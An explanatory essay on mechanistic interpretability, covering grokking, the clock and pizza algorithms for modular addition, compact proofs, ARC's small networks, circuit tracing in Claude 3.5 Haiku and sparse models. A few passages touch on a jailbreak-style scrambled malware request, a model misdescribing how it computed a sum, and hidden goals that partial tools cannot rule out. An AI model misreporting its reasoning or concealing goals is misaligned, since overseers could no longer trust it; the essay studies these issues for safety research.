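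In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a small transformer that does modular addition. Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, turn each item of the input into a list of numbers and use a step called attention to control how much information passes from one item to another. This one has roughly 227,000 weights, with one attention layer followed by a layer of 512 neurons. It gives each of the 113 possible answers a score and picks the highest. The numbers to be added are input as arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input indicates that 51 comes after 50.

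The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it became almost perfectly accurate on the rest too. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

### Turning numbers into angles

The learned algorithm is easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock. Each hour has an angle, measured from 12, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Adding the angles gives 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. Angles repeat after a full turn, so the algorithm needs no separate step for taking the remainder.

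The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine. To add two angles A and B in this form, it needs the cosine and sine of A + B, which school trigonometry supplies:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 10 o'clock, the cosine is 0.5 and the sine is −0.866. For 3 o'clock, they are 0 and 1. The formulas give 0.866 and 0.5, which are the cosine and sine of 30°.

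The last step scores each candidate answer. If C is the candidate's angle, its score is

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

The score is 1 for the right answer and falls as the candidate moves away from it. In the example, 1 o'clock scores 1, 2 o'clock scores 0.866 and 7 o'clock scores −1.

On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring answers are so close together that they score almost the same. If the right answer is 17, then 18 scores 0.998. The network separates them better by using five clocks that run at different speeds, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency k, going up by one moves the hand k/113 of a full turn. At frequency 14, each step is about 45°, so 18 scores only 0.71. But eight steps make almost exactly one turn, so 25 scores 0.998, and the network needs the other frequencies to rule it out.

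The table shows the scores of four candidates for 50 + 80. It weights the five frequencies equally, which is a simplification.

| Candidate | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 33, so 17 wins easily.

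### Tests by removal

Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies in the weights. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies are prominent in the network's representation of the numbers, and only five of those matter later. The weights from the neurons to the answers consist almost entirely of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the weights' overall size.

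The researchers then tested how well the explanation matches what the network computes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's loss, the measure of error used in training. Removing everything except those five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. Replacing the activations of 433 neurons with simple formulas that each used a single frequency raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. When the researchers removed the ten waves and kept everything else, the network did worse than guessing.

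Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to study grokking. They tested earlier versions of the network with only the five frequencies and found that the algorithm had been forming gradually since about the 1,400th pass, long before accuracy on new pairs rose. Accuracy jumped later, while training was removing the memorized answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated this way of tracking what a network learns.

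### The same sums by another route

The formulas for cos(A + B) and sin(A + B) need products such as cos A cos B. Attention can multiply, because one number can control how much information passes on from the other. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. In some of these networks, they fixed the attention to weight both numbers equally, so it could only average the two points on the circle.

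On an ordinary clock, the point halfway between 12 and 1 lies in the direction of 15°. The point halfway between 5 and 8, which also add up to 1 on a clock, lies in the opposite direction. The midpoint of every pair that adds up to 1 lies on the line joining these two directions, and each other sum has its own line. Zhong and colleagues called this procedure the pizza because the lines divide the clock face into slices. They called the earlier procedure the clock.

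The pizza's scores depend on how far the midpoint is from the centre:

|cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The first factor is 0.97 for 12 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, although both sums are 1. It is zero for opposite hours. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the two sums can't be told apart from the midpoints. Using several frequencies helps because two numbers that are opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another.

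When Zhong and colleagues reduced a fixed-attention network to a single frequency, it failed completely when the two numbers differed by certain amounts, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the reduced network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. Before the reduction, this network and the clock networks all got every sum right, so nobody could have told them apart by their answers.

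Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in clear circles. Among those with two to four layers, 6% to 12% did. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work.

### The layer that stayed a black box

The midpoint's direction gives half of A + B, and the layer of neurons has to turn it into A + B. Trying every input showed Zhong and colleagues that the layer did this, but not how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives an explanation.

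Each neuron has its own angle φ. It responds most strongly when the midpoint lies in that direction, and not at all when the midpoint is more than 90° away. It gives its highest score to the answer at 2φ. For 12 + 1, the midpoint is at 15°. A neuron with φ = 45° gives its highest score to the answer at 90°, or 3 o'clock. Another with φ = −15° responds just as strongly and gives its highest score to 11 o'clock. Both answers are wrong, but adding the two neurons' scores gives a wave that peaks halfway between 11 and 3 o'clock, at the correct answer, 1 o'clock.

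In a trained network, the neurons' angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so their errors mostly cancel. With infinitely many neurons the total would be the area under a curve:

∫ max(0, cos((A + B)/2 − φ)) cos(C − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(A + B − C)

Here φ runs once around the circle. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates this area by adding up rectangles, one for each neuron.

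Although the full network had fixed attention, the clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation in its scores and the pizza formula for only 86%. A small, easily dismissed part of the neurons' input explains why. For most neurons, one frequency explains more than 96% of the variation in the input, and the largest part of the rest is usually a wave at twice that frequency. Two numbers that are opposite each other at one frequency are in the same place at twice the frequency, so the extra wave helps exactly where the pizza algorithm is weakest. The leftovers that Nanda and colleagues removed had done slight harm, but these were useful, though no one could have told that from their small size.

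### Was there ever a clock?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of trained networks and concluded that the clock procedure does not occur naturally. Networks with ordinary attention also average the two points. The researchers found the pizza's disc of midpoints in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of a clock.

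If this also holds for the network that adds modulo 113, Nanda and colleagues were right about how the algorithm begins and ends but wrong about the middle. Their removal tests would not have revealed the mistake. The pizza algorithm also produces the cosine and sine of A + B at the same frequencies, so the tests confirmed what the layer of neurons passes on to the final step but not how the layer computes it. The extra wave found by Yip and colleagues might also partly explain why the clock formula fitted so well.

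In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all these networks share a more abstract algorithm, which resembles finding a number from its remainders. A whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. Each frequency narrows down the answer in a similar way, though less exactly. Frequency 14, for example, leaves 17, 25 and 33 as strong candidates. They also show that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

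*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains where the frequencies come from, using a simpler network without attention. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows fastest and eventually dominates the others. Most of the paper's mathematical results assume neurons that square their input, although its experiments used the usual rule.

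*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the explanation to multiplication. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Because 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, 2 × 6 is the fifth power, 5. Labelling each number by its exponent turns multiplication into addition. An earlier study had found that networks trained to multiply used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. Evidently, a network can look unstructured because the people studying it lack the right intermediate definition.

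### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed measuring how complete an explanation is by using it to prove that the network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. A good explanation should allow a short proof that guarantees nearly the true accuracy. Running the network on every input also proves its accuracy, but that proof is very long and requires no understanding of how the network works.

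They tried this on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy whichever number gets the most. There are about 17 million possible lists. Checking them all takes about 140 trillion operations and shows that the networks are right 99.9% of the time on average.

A shorter proof uses the fact that the network's calculation splits into separate paths. For the list 9, 40, 12, 30, the proof checks the network on lists made only of 40, 30 and 9, and on lists made only of 40, 30 and 12, always with 30 last. If the network is right on all of these, it must be right on the original list. The same checks cover many other lists, so the proof needs only about 34 million operations, and it guarantees 95% accuracy. An even shorter proof uses more of the explanation, for instance by treating all sufficiently small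 numbers alike. It takes about 2 million operations but guarantees only 70% accuracy.

Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to their rectangles. They proved an upper bound on the error in the area without trying every input. The bound is 48% to 70% of the area's average size, depending on the frequency, while the actual error is 3% to 5%. A bound below 100% shows that the explanation has some content. They attribute the large gap between the bound and the actual error to having no efficient way to calculate how much the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel.

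Compact proofs also provide a way to compare rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used them on networks trained to combine two elements of a group, such as two ways of reordering four objects. A more complete explanation gave shorter proofs and better guarantees than earlier explanations did.

### When the leftovers count as noise

A proof has to allow for the worst case in the parts of the network it leaves unexplained. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points, and 100 unexplained terms could each change that lead by up to 0.1 in either direction. If the terms are independent and random, they typically change the lead by about 0.6 in total, so the network is almost always right. But they could all reduce the lead, by up to 10 in total, so a proof based only on their maximum size can't guarantee that the network is right.

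Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified three sets of weights that the network multiplies together to determine its attention. Each simplification left only a small error, but in the worst case the errors combined into one far larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They could have calculated the real combined error by multiplying out the full sets of weights, but they had simplified the weights to avoid that work.

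The score also depends on how tightly the proof bounds the error left by its simplifications. In one group of proofs, the researchers simplified a part of the network that hardly affects the answer. A standard bound on the resulting error guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%. A better bound raised this to 63%, with a proof of about the same length. The low figure therefore came mostly from the crude bound, so a weak guarantee is not by itself good evidence that people misunderstand a network.

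Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors in different layers don't accumulate. If so, even someone who knew a network's whole algorithm could not give a short proof that it works. They suggest settling for estimates of typical behavior, which may not hold in the worst case.

### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, uses estimates of this kind. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC counts something as an explanation if it yields an estimate of the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights. Measuring the accuracy on random examples doesn't count, but an explanation should give at least as good an estimate as that method does with the same amount of computing.

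ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest network has two neurons and ten weights. It takes two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. After analysing this network, ARC built a perfect version by hand. When this version reads the first number, x, one neuron stores x if it is positive, and the other stores −x if x is negative. After it reads the second number, y, the first neuron holds y − x if that is positive, and the other holds x − y if that is positive. A positive value in the first neuron means the first number is smaller. For 3 and 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number, then 2 and 0 after the second.

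The trained version does almost the same thing, but the boundary between its two answers is slightly off. ARC calculated from the weights that it should make about one error in 13,000 lists, very close to the measured rate. Getting an equally precise figure by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of lists.

ARC also measures how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. A check that had an even chance of failing counts as one bit of surprise, and finding that two numbers agree to one part in 2,048 counts as 11 bits. The surprises in the explanation of the ten-weight network add up to about 40 bits. ARC thinks training may have had to select the weights about that precisely, which would leave no surprise unexplained. Checking every case would fail this test for a deeper network, because the number of cases grows so fast with depth that the surprises would soon add up to more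 information than the weights contain.

The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights and takes three numbers. The next one it studied closely has 16 neurons and 432 weights, takes ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One holds the largest of the earlier numbers, and another holds how much the latest number exceeds it. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and ARC could not separate them in the same way.

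ARC used the same ideas to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But the hand-built network has 22 neurons, and most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in it. Building it shows that ARC knows a way to solve the task, which is weaker than knowing how the trained network solves it. ARC also has no good way to estimate the trained network's accuracy without sampling. Sampling is hard to beat because testing the network on 1,000 random lists measures its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. ARC has offered finding such an estimate as an open challenge and says that matching sampling on most of its larger networks would be a major breakthrough.

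The transformer that adds modulo 113 has about 500 times as many weights as this network, yet people can say much more about what the transformer's neurons do. The same few waves recur throughout its weights, so one explanation covers hundreds of neurons, as one did for the curve detectors. But nobody has shown that the explanation would pass ARC's test.

ARC hopes to eventually produce its estimates with an algorithm that works on networks of any size. It calls this approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not "interpretability". Such an algorithm could predict a network's accuracy from its weights without helping anyone understand the network.

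## A language model: tracing how one answer is produced

Language models are far larger than the networks ARC studies. In 2025 a team at Anthropic tried to explain how a language model produces a single word in reply to a single prompt, which is less ambitious than a full account of the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a fairly small model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

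### From a prompt to a graph

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs one new token at a time. In most layers, attention comes first, and then a set of neurons processes the information at each token. Superposition makes these neurons hard to interpret, so the researchers first replace them with something easier to understand.

The replacement is a second network called a cross-layer transcoder. It takes the neurons' input and predicts their output, so it can stand in for them, whereas a sparse autoencoder only describes a layer's activations. Training pushes nearly all of the transcoder's units, which the researchers call features, to zero on any one token. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 are active on an average token. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can add to the output of that layer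 and all later ones, so a single feature can replace a chain of similar ones.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the copy's average error is 21.7%, on a scale where 0 is a perfect copy. The team also built a transcoder for a research model with 18 layers. When the transcoder replaced all the neurons, the most likely next token stayed the same for about half of the test prompts. The test left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident.

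The researchers then correct these errors for the prompt they are studying. They run the original model, record how far off the transcoder is at each point, and add the difference back as an "error node". They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much information passes from each token to each other token. These changes force the corrected version to give exactly the same output as the original, but only on this prompt. Error nodes affect later features, but nobody knows what the nodes represent.

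With attention fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum, so the researchers can draw the whole calculation as a graph, which they call an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The value of an edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight that connects them. In an invented example, if "Texas" has an activation of 4 and its weight to "say Austin" is 0.5, the edge's value is 2. If "say a capital" contributes 3 and an error node contributes 1, the total input to "say Austin" is 6, and the sixth that comes from the error node is unexplained.

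Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so a program prunes it, keeping the nodes that contribute most to the output. This typically removes nine out of ten nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about a fifth. Making a graph small enough to understand means losing part of the explanation. For one prompt about an acronym, the completeness score fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

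Finally, the researchers label the features by looking at texts that activate them, and group those that have the same role in this prompt. In another prompt, which was about an acronym, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers treated them as one because only the word's first letter mattered. Such a group is a chunk in Miller's sense, made for a single prompt. The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no program produced all the groups they needed.

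### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first. The model might go through a similar step, or training might have given it a direct association between Dallas and Austin, and either would produce the same answer.

Lindsey and colleagues' graph contains both routes. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. These two groups together activate "say Austin". Other edges lead directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

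The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers had to test it on the original model. They suppressed groups of features by setting their activations to a negative multiple of the usual values, a stronger change than setting them to zero. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not "Texas". When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

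The most convincing test replaced the middle step. A prompt about Oakland activates "California" features where the prompt about Dallas activates "Texas" ones. The researchers suppressed "Texas" on the Dallas prompt and activated "California" instead, and the model output "Sacramento". A direct association can't explain this, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". The later part of the calculation evidently uses whichever state the middle step supplies, much as a later step in a proof uses a lemma. In some swaps, where the inserted place was not an American state, the researchers had to intervene more strongly to change the answer.

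These tests are less strict than they sound. The researchers usually alter several features at once, check mainly whether the effects go in the expected direction, and use the layers where the effect is largest. The procedure also holds some activations fixed, which guarantees some of the agreement between predicted and observed effects inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch to Sacramento.

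### How often the method works, and what it misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Even in those, they explained only a small fraction of what the model does. They write that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and see the overall picture within one to two hours, but that tests take more time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an estimate of a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words. Each graph covers one output token, so at one to two hours per graph, a reply of 100 tokens would take 100 to 200 hours.

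One reason for the failures is that the method copies the attention patterns without explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)". It doesn't show the interesting part, how the model singled out 1945, because that depends on attention, which determines which option the model takes information from.

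In other cases, error nodes hide how the model reached its answer. When the researchers gave the model a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. Such text is rare in the training data, so the transcoder probably copies the model badly there. This makes the method less useful for studying attacks, which often use unusual text.

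The graphs also show only active features, but a feature can matter because it was suppressed. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default when someone asks a question. A famous name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that suppress these default ones. The researchers found this by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A graph for Jordan alone would have left out the suppressed features.

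Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the corrected replacement predicts the original model's response to a change. One layer after the change, the two responses were similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The graphs were better at ranking effects, with a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the original model.

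### From one answer to the whole model

A record of merge sort sorting the list 5, 2, 4, 1 would contain five comparisons and their results. It would explain how that list was sorted, but someone who had never seen the algorithm could not use the record to sort a different list. An attribution graph is a similar record of one run. It is even less complete, because nobody can calculate a model's output from such a graph alone, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The graph shows how strongly one node influenced another on this prompt, but not how the second would respond to a different input.

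Collecting many graphs doesn't solve this by itself. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model says "during", so an explanation of one such answer may not apply to another. The problem got worse with larger transcoders, although these copy the model more accurately.

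The transcoder has weights between features that stay the same on every prompt, and these could in principle describe the whole replacement model. But millions of features share the same channels, so nearly every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. Many of the strongest connections of a feature for naming games led to unrelated concepts. The researchers got a more sensible list by favoring pairs that are often active together. But this correction hides the connections that explain why a feature is inactive, because a feature is rarely active at the same time as one that suppresses it.

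The fixed weights were easier to read on a narrow subject. Ameisen and colleagues studied the features that are active when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, one route estimates the rough size of the sum, and another works out that it ends in 5. The second route needs an intermediate step. A feature's input is the sum of a contribution from each number, so its inputs on four problems must satisfy

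input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each of two numbers and is active whenever the total is positive. If it is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, their combined total is positive. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same contributions and so have the same combined total, which means the feature must also be active on at least one of them, though neither adds up to 5. Such a feature therefore can't detect a sum directly from the two numbers. The model first uses features for particular pairs, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Several of these activate a feature for sums that end in 5.

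The researchers tested this by suppressing the feature for the 6 in 36, and the model answered 98. The last digit fits the account, because adding 9 to itself gives 18. But suppressing the 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92. The routes seem to be real, but the account doesn't yet predict which wrong answer the model will give.

### Training a model to be easier to take apart

Some of these difficulties arise because the network wasn't trained to be readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to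 spread a concept over many neurons.

The OpenAI team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well when every other part of the model was held at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task.

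In one task, the model must close a quoted piece of text in Python with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and Gao and colleagues could account for all of them. An early layer has one neuron that is active on both kinds of mark and another that is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. Later, attention uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the current position, where the model produces a double mark if the value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

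Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a later step checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list. In a simplified example, two opening brackets among eight tokens give an average of 0.25, and one gives 0.125, so a threshold of 0.2 separates the two cases. Among 40 tokens, two brackets give 0.05, which is below the threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. They also caused errors by putting extra opening brackets in a comment before the list.

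Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may average brackets too, or they may fail for another reason. Studying the small circuit led the researchers to this failure, which they might not have looked for otherwise.

The team chose three tasks that looked simple and studied them by hand, spending about a day on each circuit. They think the quotation circuit was small enough for someone to find without knowing the task. Its main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced it without knowing what to look for.

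Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues also could not keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ordinary ones, so they also tried using sparse models to interpret ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that convert the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the kind of quotation mark and converted that change for the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar test with colons worked less well.

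*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

### Taking apart the weights

Parameter decomposition takes an existing model and divides its weights, rather than its activations, into simple pieces that add up to the original. In a small example with two inputs, a and b, a layer calculates

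first output = 3a + b
second output = a + 3b

These weights are the sum of two pieces. The first computes a + b and adds twice that amount to each output. The second computes a − b, adds it to the first output and subtracts it from the second output. When a and b are equal, a − b is zero, so removing the second piece has no effect. If the inputs are usually equal, the first piece alone describes most of what the layer does.

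For a real layer with a table of weights W, the method looks for pieces of the same kind:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads its pattern v from the layer's input and writes its pattern u to the output. There can be more pieces than inputs, so the method can handle superposition. The pieces are trained so that the model needs as few of them as possible on any given token.

Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced in 2025, trains a second network to predict which pieces the model needs for each token. A program then weakens the other pieces by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same, whichever of them it weakens. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so the method counts both as needed.

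This rule might let us combine explanations of single answers. Without it, we could invent a separate piece for every prompt that gives the right output on that prompt alone. Each answer would have a very short explanation, but together the explanations would only be a list of prompts and answers. The rule excludes such pieces because switching on several at once would make their answers wrong. If the pieces pass the test, we can combine those that explain one answer with those that explain another and still get both answers.

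Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 method searches for the most damaging way to weaken the unneeded pieces, which removes most of the reliance on luck. They applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They found about 10,000 pieces in use, and the model needs an average of 205 of them for each token. Many have a recognizable role. One responds to forms of "to be", and it interacts with another that responds to words such as "there" and "it". The researchers changed which emoticons the model predicts by changing the output of a single piece.

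The result is still some way from a faithful account. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. The search for damaging combinations also still succeeds if it runs long enough. On a measure where 0 means identical, the difference from the original's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition has to survive every possible combination, because a search can exploit random noise in parts that hardly matter, but they don't know how much resistance to the search is enough. Small leftovers caused the same difficulty for compact proofs.

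Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, which has roughly 120 times as many weights. They divided the activations and the weights together and tied each piece of the weights to the features it reads or writes, which let them train on one part of the model at a time instead of checking the final output. They used the method to recover the mechanisms of a well-known circuit and to edit the model, but they did not describe everything the model does.

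### AI systems that label and trace

A person can't label millions of features or thousands of pieces by hand, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels that a language model had written, but generally found human labels more reliable. Human labels could also be wrong: for example, from the texts that activated one feature, the team thought it detected sums ending in 5, but it actually detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They noticed the mistake only because they could test addition features on all 10,000 problems, which nobody can do for a feature related to refusing requests.

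Bushnaq and colleagues used a language model to test whether their pieces have a consistent meaning. They gave it several passages that activate a piece and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. After the researchers filtered out weak effects, the pieces did about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders. The test shows whether a language model can detect something the passages have in common, but not whether a given label is correct. Their labelling system missed that two of the pieces respond to a token's position, just after the start of a text, rather than its meaning.

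Tracing is further behind. Bushnaq and colleagues followed the connections between pieces by hand for a few prompts, and they name automation as the next step. Gao and colleagues suspect that automated work has lacked good units for describing a model, and that their sparse circuits could supply them. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) describes a planned system that would propose explicit hypotheses about a model and test them. Experts would check the explanations, and people would make changes whose side effects the system had predicted. The agenda doesn't yet report results.

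Even if such a system worked, it wouldn't be obvious who understood the model. Reading 30 million labels at one per second would take about four years of full-time work, and reading the connections between them would take far longer. A researcher would instead ask the system about one behaviour and get a short account. She could accept the account on trust, or she could test it, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they swapped Texas for California, and use it to predict new cases. With enough of these tests she might understand that behaviour well, but she would still have to trust the system about everything it had left out.

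Mathematicians who read parts of the machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis are in a similar position, except that Lean has checked the parts they haven't read. No program can check a label this way. Asking the model doesn't help much. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, but they had found a different method inside the model.

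Ameisen and colleagues remark in passing that in future it may be enough for AI systems to understand the features. That may be true for some purposes, such as removing a fault from a model, because a company can test directly whether the repair works. But if people want to know whether they can trust AI systems, and only another AI system can follow the explanation, they then need to know whether they can trust that second system.

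### The dispute over full reverse engineering

Neel Nanda, who led the work on the network that adds modulo 113, now runs the Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of models. In late 2025 he announced that the team had given up trying to understand models completely. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, said Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead. According to *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda thinks that models are too complicated for researchers ever to give the firm guarantees some people want, but that partial understanding is already useful for safety.

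His other reasons concern how research makes progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's statement of the new approach, warns that curiosity-driven work can get lost in details. It recommends choosing a task on which success can be measured and trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the reasoning that a model writes out, and using more complicated tools only if these fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives an example from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet's ability to recognize when it is being tested. Steering, a simple method that adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations, worked better than more complex methods.

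*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by one of the researchers behind the weight-sparse models, replies that claims of the project's failure are exaggerated. It notes that circuits have become simpler and their tests stricter, and argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that the most important discoveries rarely start with a plan for their use. Newton and Darwin, it argues, could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and would have done worse if they had considered only projects likely to prove useful within ten years.

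*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a different objection, about the measured tasks. It argues that a method that looks inside a model requires more resources than one that doesn't, yet has to beat it on the same score. Researchers will then keep whatever raises the score, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. The paper also criticizes tools that use one language model to describe another model's activations in words, because the description may be made up and nobody can trace which part of the activations led to it.

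Goodfire, where Bushnaq works, compares models to software, which engineers must understand to edit and repair. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* says researchers should be able to trace a model's problems to their causes and fix them precisely. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this being possible. The emoticon edit is a small example of such a repair, though making it didn't require explaining the other 10,000 or so pieces.

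Lindsey and colleagues give a reason to look inside a model even without a task in mind. They set out to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming poems without planning, but they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the end of the first line, before the model had begun the second. The second line ended in "rabbit", and when they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Krakauer and colleagues had argued that brain researchers need a hypothesis before they look at the circuits. Lindsey and colleagues had a hypothesis about the model, and they learned from the graph that it was wrong.

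But this is an argument for good tools, and the tool in question was only partial. Nanda's team could use it too, because Anthropic released a version for models with public weights in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

The two positions differ most on what to conclude when a search finds nothing. A tool that explains only part of a model can reveal a hidden goal but can't rule one out, because the goal may lie in the part the tool misses. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that if their own method failed to find a problem, this would be only slight evidence that a model is safe. Ruling out a problem would take something much closer to a full account of the model, which is the strongest reason to keep trying for one.

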